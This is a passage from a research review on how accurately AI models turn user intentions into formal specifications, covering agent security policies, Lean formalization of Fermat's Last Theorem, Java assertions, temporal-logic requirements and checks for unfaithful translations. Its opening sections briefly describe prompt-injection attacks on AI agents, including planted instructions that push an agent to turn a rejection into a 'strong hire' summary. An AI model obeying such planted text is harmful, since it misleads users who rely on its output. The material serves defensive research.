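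Human review still seems to help. In *Only What You've Signed up For*, Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of policies for the same AgentDojo tasks. Language models wrote one set without help, and people revised a model's drafts over several rounds to produce the other. The same program enforced both sets, and the same attacker could try up to 100 versions of each planted instruction. No attack succeeded against the reviewed policies. Attacks on the unreviewed policies succeeded in about 10% of banking cases and in none of the other three areas. But people can't revise a policy over several rounds for every request, and Cardei and colleagues treat the reviewed policies as an upper bound on quality.

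A more capable translator can't make up for a policy language that lacks the right concepts. In one example, the user wants to refund an account "for what they've sent me". Claude Opus 5 wrote a policy that restricts the payment to that account but doesn't limit the amount. It couldn't set a limit because the policy language, unlike Sapien's, can't refer to values that the agent discovers during the task.

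### Harm inside a permitted call

Most of the attacks that got past Sapien, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on the meaning of text, usually text the agent wrote. For example, one attacker wanted the agent to turn a candidate's rejection into a "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. A policy can ensure that the agent writes only to the right file, but no simple check on the tool call can establish that the summary is accurate. Sapien can ask another language model a narrow question, such as whether an e-mail faithfully summarizes a document. In the test, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could fool this model too, so their figures exclude any protection it might provide.

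*Environment Steering* (2026) describes a system that can also generate rules for the agent's answer. When a user asks for a summary of the patient Jane Smith's recent visit, one rule checks the answer against a blacklist and another forbids any reference to other patients. Forbidding such references comes closer to the intention of protecting privacy than limiting recipients does. The researchers checked the rules by hand and warn that generated rules may be too strict, too permissive or missing.

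In the interview example, the user may never have said that the supervisor shouldn't hear about the interview, so the translator would have to add such a rule without being told to.

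## How accurately does AI turn intentions into formal statements?

A translator can write an unfaithful specification for three reasons. It can misread clear text, for example by writing "less than two days" where the user said "at most two days". It can give an ambiguous instruction a meaning the user didn't intend. Or the formal language may lack the vocabulary, as when a policy language has no term for the purpose of a message. Most published tests measure misreading, because they start from text that already describes the formula fairly precisely.

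### Mathematics

In August 2026, dozens of AI agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs so that software can check every step.

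Fermat's Last Theorem itself was easy to state formally. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line formal statement, which was the only Lean they wrote. A program confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. AI agents wrote all the other statements. Before working on a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true, which caught several false statements early.

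A mistake in an intermediate statement could waste time, but it couldn't make the result wrong. If an agent had given the name "Mazur's theorem" to something weaker than the real theorem, either the weaker version would have been enough for the rest of the proof, or the proof would have failed and Lean would have rejected it. The final statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so its meaning doesn't depend on what the agents wrote along the way. A local specification has no such statement above it to expose mistakes, so it has to be right itself.

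Another theorem with a very long proof classifies the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry. Scientific American puts the proof at about 15,000 pages but calls the theorem "quite simple". According to the theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

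The definitions need more care in the classification of finite simple groups than in Fermat's theorem. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification in Lean without proving it. The statement is a short list of alternatives, but it relies on definitions of the sporadic groups, most of them given by generators and the equations they satisfy. A computer-checked proof might not reveal an error in these definitions. For example, if the definition of "sporadic" accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial, and Lean would accept a proof of it. People therefore have to read the definitions as well as the theorem. Mathematicians can do this because they already agree on what each sporadic group is.

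The Fermat project is strong evidence that AI can build definitions and proofs on a very large scale. It is much weaker evidence that AI can formalize vague intentions, because mathematicians had settled what the theorem meant long before any AI worked on it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports a similar judgement from a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, who thinks the result shows what formalization can now do but reveals nothing about mathematics.

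Weaker models make mistakes even when the source is exact. In *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization*, Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2026) had a group of mostly small models translate theorems together with their proofs. Lean had to accept each result, and AI judges scored its logic, mathematical content and style. After repeated revision, the translations got full marks on everything for 49% of the problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and 18% of those in ProofNet, which contains university-level theorems. Some of the others may have been faithful translations that lost marks only for style.

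### Definitions come first

In *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, Min, He and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers focus too much on translating single statements. A real project needs "an entire web of axioms, definitions, and lemmas" before anyone can state the theorem they care about. They want AI to formalize complete theories as structured libraries.

The Fermat project supports them. Some early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and the dependencies between them. It also stores an English description of each statement so that agents can find and reuse earlier work.

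The contacts formula for the e-mail assistant also depends on definitions of terms such as "private" and "contact". A translator that writes a new rule for each message can take these definitions from a shared library or invent them each time. With a library, "private" means the same thing in a delivery and in a job application, but somebody has to write and check definitions that work in all situations, which is much of the work of writing a general specification. If the translator invents the definitions, the user has to check them as well as the rule. This favours a compromise with a fixed vocabulary and a new rule for each situation. Sahil would presumably object that the vocabulary should also change with the context.

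### Assertions about Java code

Programmers' assertions are less exact than theorems but still fairly precise. An assertion is a condition that should hold at some point in a program, such as when an operation has finished. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) built a tool called Monty to translate assertions from English into formal statements. They tested it on 541 assertions from 22 Java classes (units of code) that implement lists, sets and similar collections.

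One example concerns inserting an item into a list. If the position is valid, the new item should be there afterwards. A correct translation must allow insertion at the very end, where the position equals the list's old length. One candidate formula required the position to be less than that length, which excludes this case. Another could crash when the inserted item was null, Java's value for "no object".

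Monty works in four steps:

1. A language model writes five candidate formulas.
2. Software discards any that don't compile, then runs the Java code on automatically generated inputs to see which of the others hold.
3. The model describes each formula in English, and a judge compares this description with the original, clause by clause, looking for anything missing or added. Monty averages eight scores between −1 and 1 and drops candidates that fall below 0.6.
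4. Monty keeps the best formula that passed the tests and the best one that failed them. If it has both, it finds a concrete case on which they disagree and asks the user for the right verdict.

Monty keeps a formula even if it failed, because the fault may lie in the code. A tool that assumed the code was correct would choose whichever reading the code satisfies, and so hide the bug. In the list example, Monty would show the user what happens when someone inserts null and ask whether the assertion should hold. In the experiments, a program that knew the right formula answered in place of a user.

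Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote a correct first formula for 75% of the 416 assertions in the main dataset. Of the formulas that Monty returned, 91.6% were correct. For 39 assertions that one of the researchers wrote by hand, the corresponding figures were 64% and 85%.

Nearly all of this improvement came from withholding doubtful answers. In the main dataset, the model's first answer was right 312 times and Monty's final answer 315 times, but Monty left about 72 assertions untranslated. On the handwritten assertions, correct answers fell from 25 to 23, and Monty withheld 12. A programmer can easily accept this because they can write the missing assertions, but an e-mail assistant that has no rule for the current message must stop, ask the user or rely on its base rules.

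Liu and colleagues also compared five models on 96 of the assertions:

| Model | First answer right | At least one of five right | Right among those Monty returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 75.0% | 81.2% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.0% | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| GPT-oss | 77.1% | 93.8% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.6% | 92.7% | 92.6% |

The filters help much less when the model is strong. With Claude Opus 4.8, Monty gave only one more correct answer than the model alone. Even at GPT-5.5's 95.6% accuracy, a translator writing 100 local specifications a day would get four or five wrong. Newer, stronger models may do better.

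The main dataset made the task fairly easy. Another AI model had written the English by describing the correct formulas, so the text nearly always contained the necessary information. The Java classes also supplied the vocabulary, such as a function that returns the length of a list. Real users are less likely to provide all the necessary information or a ready-made vocabulary.

The results were much worse for 66 assertions that the researchers had deliberately made false or misleading. GPT-oss translated 55% of them correctly at the first attempt and 58% with Monty. Qwen2.5-Coder translated 17% correctly at the first attempt and 8% with Monty. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are biased towards assertions that look valid. The same bias may affect requests that are clear but unusual. If a user plans to collect a parcel in person and tells the assistant not to give the courier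 an address, a translator might still write the usual rule for deliveries.

### Requirements with several meanings

Engineers' requirements leave more room for interpretation. For *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) collected 218 real requirements from five sources, covering a medical ventilator, robots for the nuclear industry, an autopilot and several other systems. The translator had to express them in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

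Under one of the autopilot requirements, exceeding sensor limits shall "latch an autopilot pullup". This could apply only the first time the aircraft exceeds a limit, or every time. The requirement also doesn't specify exactly when the pull-up must begin or how long it must last. Experts who listed the reasonable readings of such requirements found as many as 64 for a single sentence about the ventilator.

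Mendoza and colleagues' tool, ARTEMIS, has the language model write a restricted form of English instead of logic. The restricted English has fixed slots for when the requirement applies, what triggers it, how soon the system must respond and what it must do. Every way of filling the slots has exactly one translation into logic. ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as the best competing method with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as accurate with GPT-4.1. Many competing methods got none of the more complex requirements right.

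A requirement counted as a success if any of ten candidates matched any reading the experts considered reasonable. A translator that writes rules on its own has a harder task, because it must choose one candidate that matches what the particular user meant.

ARTEMIS can also help a user choose among the candidates by showing short examples of behaviour, which the user marks as allowed or not. About half the remaining candidates permit each example, so choosing among $n$ candidates usually takes about $\log_2 n$ questions, or ten for 1,000 candidates. In tests with simulated users, choosing took at most 11 questions with ARTEMIS and up to 93 with an earlier tool.

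Good questions can't identify the right formula if it isn't among the candidates, so Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' formulas to the list. On its own, Gemini produced no reasonable reading for 14% of the requirements, even after 1,000 attempts at each.

These results don't show how many failures came from misreading and how many from choosing the wrong meaning. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough way to tell. Its tool helps small open models, which a company can run on its own computers, translate requirements into the same kind of logic. It gives the model similar examples, forces it to write valid syntax and checks whether the formulas contradict one another. On a set of 70 requirements, the best version of the tool raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 69% to 79%.

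They then tried 36 deliberately difficult sentences. After they removed stored examples that resembled the test too closely, the tool matched the expert's formula for 18 sentences, or 23 when they also accepted other plausible readings. So five of the 18 mismatches came from ambiguity. Most of the other 13 were presumably misreadings, although one sentence was too garbled for anyone to understand.

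One of the sentences was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." Suppose $a$ is true and $b$ is false. The expert's formula begins with $\neg(a\wedge b)$, so the rule applies. Another reader might write $\neg a\wedge\neg b$, in which case the rule doesn't apply. When a stored example had the same pattern, the tool followed the reading in that example, and its translation changed when the researchers changed the example. Stored examples let an organization settle common ambiguities in advance with little effort, but one badly chosen example could affect every rule with that pattern.

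Letting the user correct the translation also works well. Andresel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on the same 36 sentences, in which OpenAI's Codex model translated at most 58% correctly by itself and 86% when a user could correct it.

### Specifications that are too weak

*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) presents a tool that formalizes longer descriptions of what a program should do. The tool first writes an outline of the formula, with some parts described only in English, and then formalizes those parts one at a time. If the user has given examples of correct inputs and outputs, a solver checks the unfinished formula against them.

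In one problem, a bomb destroys all the walls in its row and column, and the program must decide whether one bomb can destroy every wall. The description doesn't specify whether rows are numbered from zero or from one. But an example puts a bomb at position (1, 1) in a field with only one cell, so a formula that numbers rows from zero fails on that example.

Using GPT-4.1-mini, Expecto wrote correct specifications for 103 of 164 basic programming problems and 59 of 127 competition problems. The best results from NL2Postcond, an earlier tool that Lahiri helped to build, were 86 and 24. Expecto was given three examples per problem, and without them its totals fell to 93 and 40. A user of the e-mail assistant could likewise supply the courier and the supervisor as examples.

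A specification counted as correct if it accepted every known correct output and rejected more than half of the incorrect ones, so a specification that passed could still be too permissive, accepting almost half of the incorrect outputs.

Specifications for real software were much harder to write. Lee and Heo used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs, and had Expecto write specifications for 501 methods, the individual operations in a class. Only 42 of the specifications accepted all the correct behaviour and also caught the bug. Another 401 accepted the correct behaviour but missed the bug. Some of these may still match the method's documentation, which doesn't necessarily mention the behaviour that went wrong. Two versions of NL2Postcond wrote 6 and 14 specifications that accepted all the correct behaviour and caught the bug.

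Lahiri describes an earlier result in which AI-written postconditions (assertions about what a function returns) caught one in eight real bugs in Defects4J. That figure is based on bugs, while Lee and Heo's is based on methods, so comparing them doesn't show whether accuracy has risen or fallen. In both cases, most of the specifications failed to catch the error they were tested on.

Weak specifications are a particular problem for safety because they seem to work until they let something harmful through, whereas a rule that is too strict soon annoys the user.

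### Requirements the formal language can't express

*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on plain-language descriptions of three robot scenarios, including coffee delivery. Gemini had to identify the requirements, decide which ones a formal model of the scenario could express, and translate those into formal statements. The researchers prepared their own answers for each stage, but did not compare Gemini with a competing method.

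Gemini missed 28 of the 71 requirements on their list. It often left out strict conditions, such as a guarantee that the robot would finish its task or a way to detect failure. It also added requirements that weren't in the description, such as keeping a safe distance when following someone. A user might well want that one, but it came from Gemini's general knowledge, and the user might not want other requirements added this way.

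The formal model couldn't express 19 of the 71 requirements. For example, it had no way to detect physical damage, so no formula could require the robot to avoid it. Gemini recognized 14 of these 19 as inexpressible and wrongly rejected only 3 of the other 52. This is encouraging, because a translator that identifies a missing term can alert the user instead of writing a poor substitute. But the system then drops the requirement, so users need to know that any later proof doesn't cover it.

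In the last stage, 56 of the 72 formulas (77.8%) were right. Only 25 were identical to the researchers' own, and an AI judge accepted the other 31 as equivalent. The researchers gave each stage the correct results of the previous one, so errors didn't accumulate. If errors had accumulated, and were independent across stages, Gemini would have produced correct formulas for only about 44% of what the model could express.

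### Which errors do better models reduce?

Better models misread text less often. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the weakest model's first answer was correct 75% of the time, and the strongest model's about 90% of the time. Most of the other studies used small or fairly old models, so their error rates probably overstate how often current models misread clear text.

Better AI models also help with missing vocabulary if they can define the new term using existing ones. The Fermat agents did this on a very large scale. But no definition can recover information that the formal model doesn't contain. If the formal model represents positions and battery charge but not damage, somebody has to add damage to it, and the robot may need another sensor. The policy language that kept Claude Opus 5 from limiting a refund had a similar gap.

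Ambiguity is the hardest of the three to remove this way. A better model will choose the common meaning more often and may also detect more often that a sentence has two meanings, but it still can't determine from "remove duplicates" alone which meaning a particular user intends. In the table above, the four larger models each failed on 6% to 10% of the assertions even with five attempts, and the strongest of them did no better than GPT-oss. This may be because the English left something open in those cases.

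Local specifications may be easier to write accurately, because "Don't share my address" is ambiguous as a general rule but fairly clear when the user has just ordered a parcel. None of these experiments tested this, because each gave the translator a fixed text and compared methods of translating it.

### "Avoid harm"

None of these experiments asked a translator to formalize an intention as open-ended as "avoid harm" or "protect my privacy" and then measured how well the result matched what people meant. The robot study comes closest, but its descriptions covered particular tasks. The experiments on policies for AI agents required translators to supply limits that users hadn't stated, but the researchers mainly counted completed tasks and successful attacks rather than checking whether the policies matched the users' intentions.

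AI's high accuracy on Java assertions is a poor guide to how well it would formalize an intention like "avoid harm." The phrase is so short that there is little to misread. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing a meaning and finding terms to express it, and better models help least with these two steps.

Accuracy is also harder to measure, because most of the tests compare the translator's formula with one that experts have written, and nobody has a correct formula for harm. Lee and Heo's method is more promising because it needs only verdicts on individual cases. Researchers could ask a group of people to judge several hundred e-mails in context, give a translator the safety intention and some of the verdicts, and check whether its formulas agreed with the rest. People would disagree about some of the e-mails, and no formula could match everyone's verdicts on those, so the researchers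 would also have to report how often people agreed with one another.

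## Can an unfaithful formalization be detected?

Even the best translators in these tests got some formulas wrong, so anyone who relies on local specifications needs a way to catch the errors. A program can't directly check a formula against what the user intended, so it has to compare the formula with the text the user wrote or with judgments about whether particular cases are acceptable. The comparison with the text can be fully automated, but it won't reveal anything the user left out. Judgments about particular cases can supply that missing information, but someone has to make them.

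### Translating back into English

The simplest check is to give an AI judge the requirement and the formula and ask whether they match. Amster and colleagues argue that seeing the requirement biases the judge, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is biased toward interpreting the formula as a description of sorting. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore uses two models. The first receives only the formula and writes a back-translation, a plain-English description of what the formula guarantees. The second, the judge, receives only the requirement and the back-translation and decides whether they express the same guarantee. Monty uses a similar comparison of two English texts as one of its filters.

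One of their examples is `remove_front`, a program that should remove the front element of an array `a` and return the rest as `c`. The formal specification requires `a` to have at least one element, and it requires the result to satisfy

`a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

In Dafny, `a[i..j]` means the elements from position `i` up to but not including position `j`, counting from zero. If `a` is [7, 8, 9], its length is 3, so the left-hand side is `a[0..2]`, or [7, 8]. The specification removes the last element instead of the first. It should have used `a[1..]`, which gives [8, 9]. The first model, which had not been told which element to remove, described `c` as containing everything except the last element. The judge compared this with the request to remove the front element and rejected the specification.

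Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, with the statements written in Dafny or in one of three languages for machine-checked mathematics (Lean, Isabelle and Rocq). Researchers usually create unfaithful examples by introducing errors into correct ones, so a judge can score well just by noticing which formulas look edited. The test therefore included 1,029 harmless rewrites, almost a third of the total. Some replace a statement $P$ with $\neg\neg P$, which looks odd but means the same, so a judge that rejects everything odd gets them wrong.

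The performance measure was macro recall, which is the average of the percentage of faithful statements that the judge accepts and the percentage of unfaithful ones that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50.

| Language | Single question | Single question with hints | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Isabelle | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Rocq | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
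| Dafny | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |

The hints, which claimcheck's judge also receives, list harmless rewrites and common kinds of error. They account for roughly 40% to 55% of claimcheck's improvement over the plain question. Most of the remaining improvement comes from accepting more faithful statements. On Lean, claimcheck caught fewer unfaithful statements than the single question with hints (88.4% compared with 95.9%), but it accepted more of the faithful ones (about 87% compared with about 70%). Macro recall gives equal weight to missing an unfaithful statement and rejecting a faithful one, which is questionable for safety rules.

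Amster and colleagues also changed one part of the tool at a time:

- Letting the judge see the formula as well as the back-translation lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points.
- Removing the back-translation from that version, so that the judge saw only the requirement and the formula, lowered it by a further 2.8 to 6.0 points.
- Showing the requirement to the model that writes the back-translation lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The tool then missed more unfaithful statements, as one would expect if the back-translation had started to echo the requirement.
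- Leaving some of the harmless rewrites out of the hints changed the score by less than a point, so the hints weren't working as an answer key.

How much the two-step method helps depends heavily on the judge. The results in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.6. With weaker judges, the method gained up to 27 points over a single plain question. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, already scored between 91.4 and 94.8 with a single plain question, and its score with the two-step method was within a point of its score with one question and the hints. In this comparison, the judge also saw the formula, so hiding it might still have helped a little. But the method seems mainly to compensate for weak judges, and it may add little to the best models of late 2026.

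The errors in this benchmark were also fairly easy to spot. In Isabelle and Rocq, 92% and 83% of the unfaithful statements were negations of a correct one, but a translator is much more likely to leave out a condition than to write the exact opposite of the request. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison from the Mathesis project that used statements a model had actually written and people had labelled. Back-translation did worse than a direct question in that comparison, scoring 0.65 against 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment used DeepSeek-V3, a much older model, so it doesn't settle which method is better now.

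No useful local specification could pass claimcheck's test against a general safety intention. Suppose the intention is "don't share private information with people who shouldn't have it", and a local specification back-translates to "only the courier may receive the postal address, and only until the parcel arrives". The specification may be exactly right for the delivery, but it would fail because the two sentences don't express the same guarantee. The judge would instead have to decide whether the specification reasonably applies the intention to this situation, a harder question that the benchmark doesn't cover.

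### Formalizing twice

In a different use of back-translation, a solver makes the final comparison. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, describe the following procedure:

1. A model translates the original text into a formula, $y_1$.
2. The model translates $y_1$ back into English.
3. The model translates that English into a second formula, $y_2$, without seeing the original text or $y_1$.
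4. A solver searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent.
5. If they aren't equivalent, a model decides which of the three translations first lost the meaning, repairs it, and repeats the later steps. It can do this up to three times.

They tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. They had prepared a fixed vocabulary for each area, so both formulas used the same terms.

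| Rules | Model | Equivalent at first | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 nearly always placed the fault in the first translation, partly because it was instructed to check that one first. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the final figures rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

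Two equivalent formulas can both be wrong. Suppose the user writes that the courier may have the address until the parcel arrives, but the first translation drops the time limit. The second step accurately describes the faulty formula as "the courier may have the address", and the third accurately formalizes that sentence. Neither formula has a time limit, so the solver finds them equivalent.

The problem is more general than this example. If $B$ is the translation into English and $F$ is the translation back into logic, the solver compares $y_1$ with

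$$y_2=F(B(y_1))$$

This comparison leaves out the original text. If the second and third translations are perfect, the two formulas will always agree, however bad the first translation is. Agreement is only indirect evidence about the first translation, because a sentence that is hard to formalize tends to cause errors at more than one step. As models get better at the later steps, agreement will become weaker evidence about the first. claimcheck has a better chance of finding the missing time limit because its judge reads the original text.

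Some evidence suggests that the indirect signal is real. Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare each rule with its back-translation, and counted the meaning as lost if the two were contradictory or unrelated. After repair, rules that failed the solver's check were counted as losing their meaning 1.45 to 2.52 times as often as rules that passed. But about 16% of the rules that passed were also counted as losing their meaning, although some of these may be mistakes by the small model.

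One of the three also read 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing the solver's verdict. Of the 14 that had passed, one had a minor flaw. Of the 11 that had failed, three had minor flaws and eight were faithful. The meaning of those eight must have been lost in a later step, so the check wrongly flagged them. The sample is too small for precise rates.

The rules that repair could not fix often had exceptions, nested conditions, or thresholds that depended on something else. Privacy rules also have many exceptions. Amrollahi and colleagues warn against using any formalization in a safety-critical system, even one that passes, unless a qualified expert has reviewed it.

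### Testing a specification on examples

A formula can also be tested much as programmers test code. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, starts from a few inputs with known correct outputs. A specification is sound if it accepts all of these outputs, so this test catches specifications that are too strict. Software then alters the outputs, and the specification's completeness is the share of altered outputs it rejects. A low share indicates that the specification is too permissive.

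GPT-4's specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which experts had labelled "strong", shows how this works. Its main condition was

$$\forall x:\; x\in \mathit{result}\;\rightarrow\;(x\in a\wedge x\in b)$$

For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the specification accepts the correct result, [4, 5]. It rejects the altered result [6], because 6 isn't in the second list. But it also accepts [4] and [5], each of which leaves out a shared element. The specification's completeness score was only 0.6. Replacing the implication $\rightarrow$ with the equivalence $\leftrightarrow$ fixes the problem, since every shared element must then appear in the result.

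Lahiri found similar gaps in other specifications with the same label. One, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, accepted any answer at least as large as the correct one. The tests also exposed human mistakes. In one case, somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a correct specification failed. The tool was an early prototype and could check only 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection.

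Later experiments show that detecting a faulty specification depends heavily on the choice of tests. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write specifications for 581 problems from programming competitions. They tested the specifications on the official test cases and on "hacks", inputs that human competitors had devised to break one another's programs. The best agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed for 77.8% of the problems. The hacks exposed faults that the official cases missed, and the measured success rate kept falling as the researchers added more tests.

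*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked AI-written specifications for Rust programs. Each specification came with a program that a verifier had already proved to satisfy it. Tests rejected 23.6% of these specifications. Of those that passed, a verifier could prove only 63.2% equivalent to a reference specification. In one example, the program should return a shortest list from a collection. The specification required the right length but didn't require that the list come from the collection, so given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9]. A test that alters a correct output exposes this fault only if the altered output happens to have the right length.

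The remaining 36.8% aren't all wrong, because the verifier can fail to prove that two specifications are equivalent when they are. The references aren't fully reliable either. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references for review, and the reviewers labelled 36 of them probably defective. After the researchers repaired one reference, the verifier proved that 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against the original were equivalent to the repaired version.

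Software could test a specification for the e-mail assistant by starting from a message that the user approves, such as one asking the supervisor for Tuesday afternoon off. It could then add "for a second-round interview" and check whether the specification blocks the new version. The policy that Conseca wrote for Alice's urgent mail would fail this test because it doesn't check the body of a message. Some changes, such as adding "thank you", are harmless, so somebody has to judge the altered messages before the software can use them.

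An organization could collect such judgements once and test every new local specification against the relevant ones. This would take little effort and bring in information that the user's sentence leaves out. The collection would amount to a partial general specification, written as examples instead of formulas, and somebody would have to keep it up to date.

### Asking the user about telling cases

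If no suitable verdicts exist, the software can prompt the user for them. TiCoder does this for cases where candidate programs disagree, then discards the programs that conflict with the user's answer.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this with 15 programmers. Lahiri describes them as professional developers, but most came from academia. For each of three tasks, GPT-3.5 had produced several faulty programs, and the researchers added one correct program. The participants had to find it. They used a different assistant for each task:

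| Assistant | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% |
| First asks whether two tests are right or wrong | 84% |
| First asks for the expected output of two tests | 64% |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, and participants found the work less demanding. The improvement to 64% wasn't significant. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw the test with that answer approved it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3.

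So recognizing a correct answer was easier than producing one, which is encouraging for people who want users to approve concrete rules. But Fakhoury and colleagues point out that participants might also have approved the test if it had shown the wrong answer. Because a single wrong reply makes TiCoder discard every correct program, they want to let users skip questions when unsure.

The researchers also told participants what each program should do, so the experiment shows that people can apply an intention they already have, but not that the questions help someone who hasn't decided what the program should do. TiCoder also removes some wrong programs, so participants had fewer to compare. That would have helped them even if the questions hadn't made the task any clearer.

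TiCoder's questions can cover only differences between the candidates it has. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) avoids this limit by generating every formula up to a certain size from a fixed vocabulary. The program discards formulas that conflict with the user's answers so far. It then picks two of the remaining formulas and queries the user about a sequence of events for which they give different results.

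In the paper's example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. One candidate formula requires only that a delivery eventually follow every pickup. The program therefore prompts the user to judge whether a robot may pick up twice and then deliver once. The user says no, which eliminates the weaker formula. If the right formula is in the set and every answer is correct, the program will find that formula or an equivalent one. In the experiments, it found all 36 target formulas, with fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial examples. However, the formulas were small, and the user was simulated and never made a mistake. The method also can't add terms that its vocabulary lacks, such as one for the purpose of a message.

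Users can also check a back-translation directly. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) describes a system in which the user reads an English version of the formula and either accepts it or explains what is wrong. One user wanted a projector room's blackout blind to stay closed for five minutes. The first formula required it to be closed only at some moment within the five minutes. The English version made the mistake obvious, and the translator corrected the formula after one reply.

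Ye and Yin also had an AI judge take the user's role on 500 requirements. Their best translators wrote an acceptable formula about 89% of the time on the first attempt, and about 99% of the time after feedback. Experts examined 634 of the formulas the full system had accepted and found five wrong, or 0.8%. In a separate comparison, judgements based on back-translations agreed with experts in 99.5% of cases, while direct comparisons of text and formula agreed in 92.8% or 94.4%, depending on the model. Some of this advantage may come from using three models for the back-translation method and only one for each direct comparison.

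Real users took part in another 280 sessions. With the four strongest translators, they accepted a formula within ten rounds in 92.5% to 100% of cases. This shows that the process is quick and satisfied users, but not that the formulas were faithful, because a user who overlooks a missing condition will still accept the formula.

### How many errors get through?

The share of accepted specifications that are still unfaithful depends on three numbers. Let $p$ be the share that are unfaithful before the check, $d$ the share of unfaithful ones that the checker catches, and $a$ the share of faithful ones that it accepts. Then the share of accepted specifications that are unfaithful is

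$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)a}$$

Suppose a translator writes 1,000 local specifications and 10% are unfaithful. At claimcheck's approximate rates on Lean, a checker would catch 88% of the unfaithful ones and accept 87% of the faithful ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 783 | 117 | 900 |
| Unfaithful | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Total | 795 | 205 | 1,000 |

The check reduces the share of unfaithful specifications from 10% to about 1.5% (12 of the 795 accepted). It also rejects 13% of the faithful specifications, and these make up more than half of all rejections.

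The single question with hints, which had a lower macro recall on Lean, would let through only about four unfaithful specifications out of 1,000, but it would also reject about 265 good ones. This may still be the better choice if the e-mail assistant only responds to a rejection by asking the user or falling back on cautious base rules. But if rejections often make the assistant refuse to work, users will probably switch the checker off.

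The result is also sensitive to $p$. If 40% of the specifications were unfaithful to begin with, about 8% of the accepted ones would be too. For open-ended intentions such as protecting privacy, $p$ is unknown.

The value of $d$ is uncertain too, because most of claimcheck's test errors were planted. Agarwal and colleagues studied natural errors by asking an AI judge about specifications that agents had written and comparing its answers with the tests. The judge approved 310 of the 336 specifications that had passed the tests and 49 of the 191 that had failed, so it missed 26% of the bad ones. Of the specifications it approved, 14% were bad, partly because over a third of all the specifications were bad. With $p$ at 10%, the same judge would leave an error rate of about 3%, twice the 1.5% for claimcheck. This is a reason to treat claimcheck's figure as optimistic, though it doesn't prove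 that natural errors are harder to catch, because the judges and tasks were different.

Ye and Yin's 0.8% is lower, but their system had some advantages. The requirements concerned measurable things such as speeds, times and whether a blind is closed, and the judge that played the user could keep correcting the translator until the judge accepted the translation.

Adding a second checker would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two checkers with the figures in the table would then leave an error rate of about 0.2% and reject 24% of the good specifications. But the same ambiguous sentence is likely to mislead both. Errors are probably more independent when the checks use different evidence, such as a back-translation and a set of verdicts on examples, than when two judges read the same text.

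### Can people keep up?

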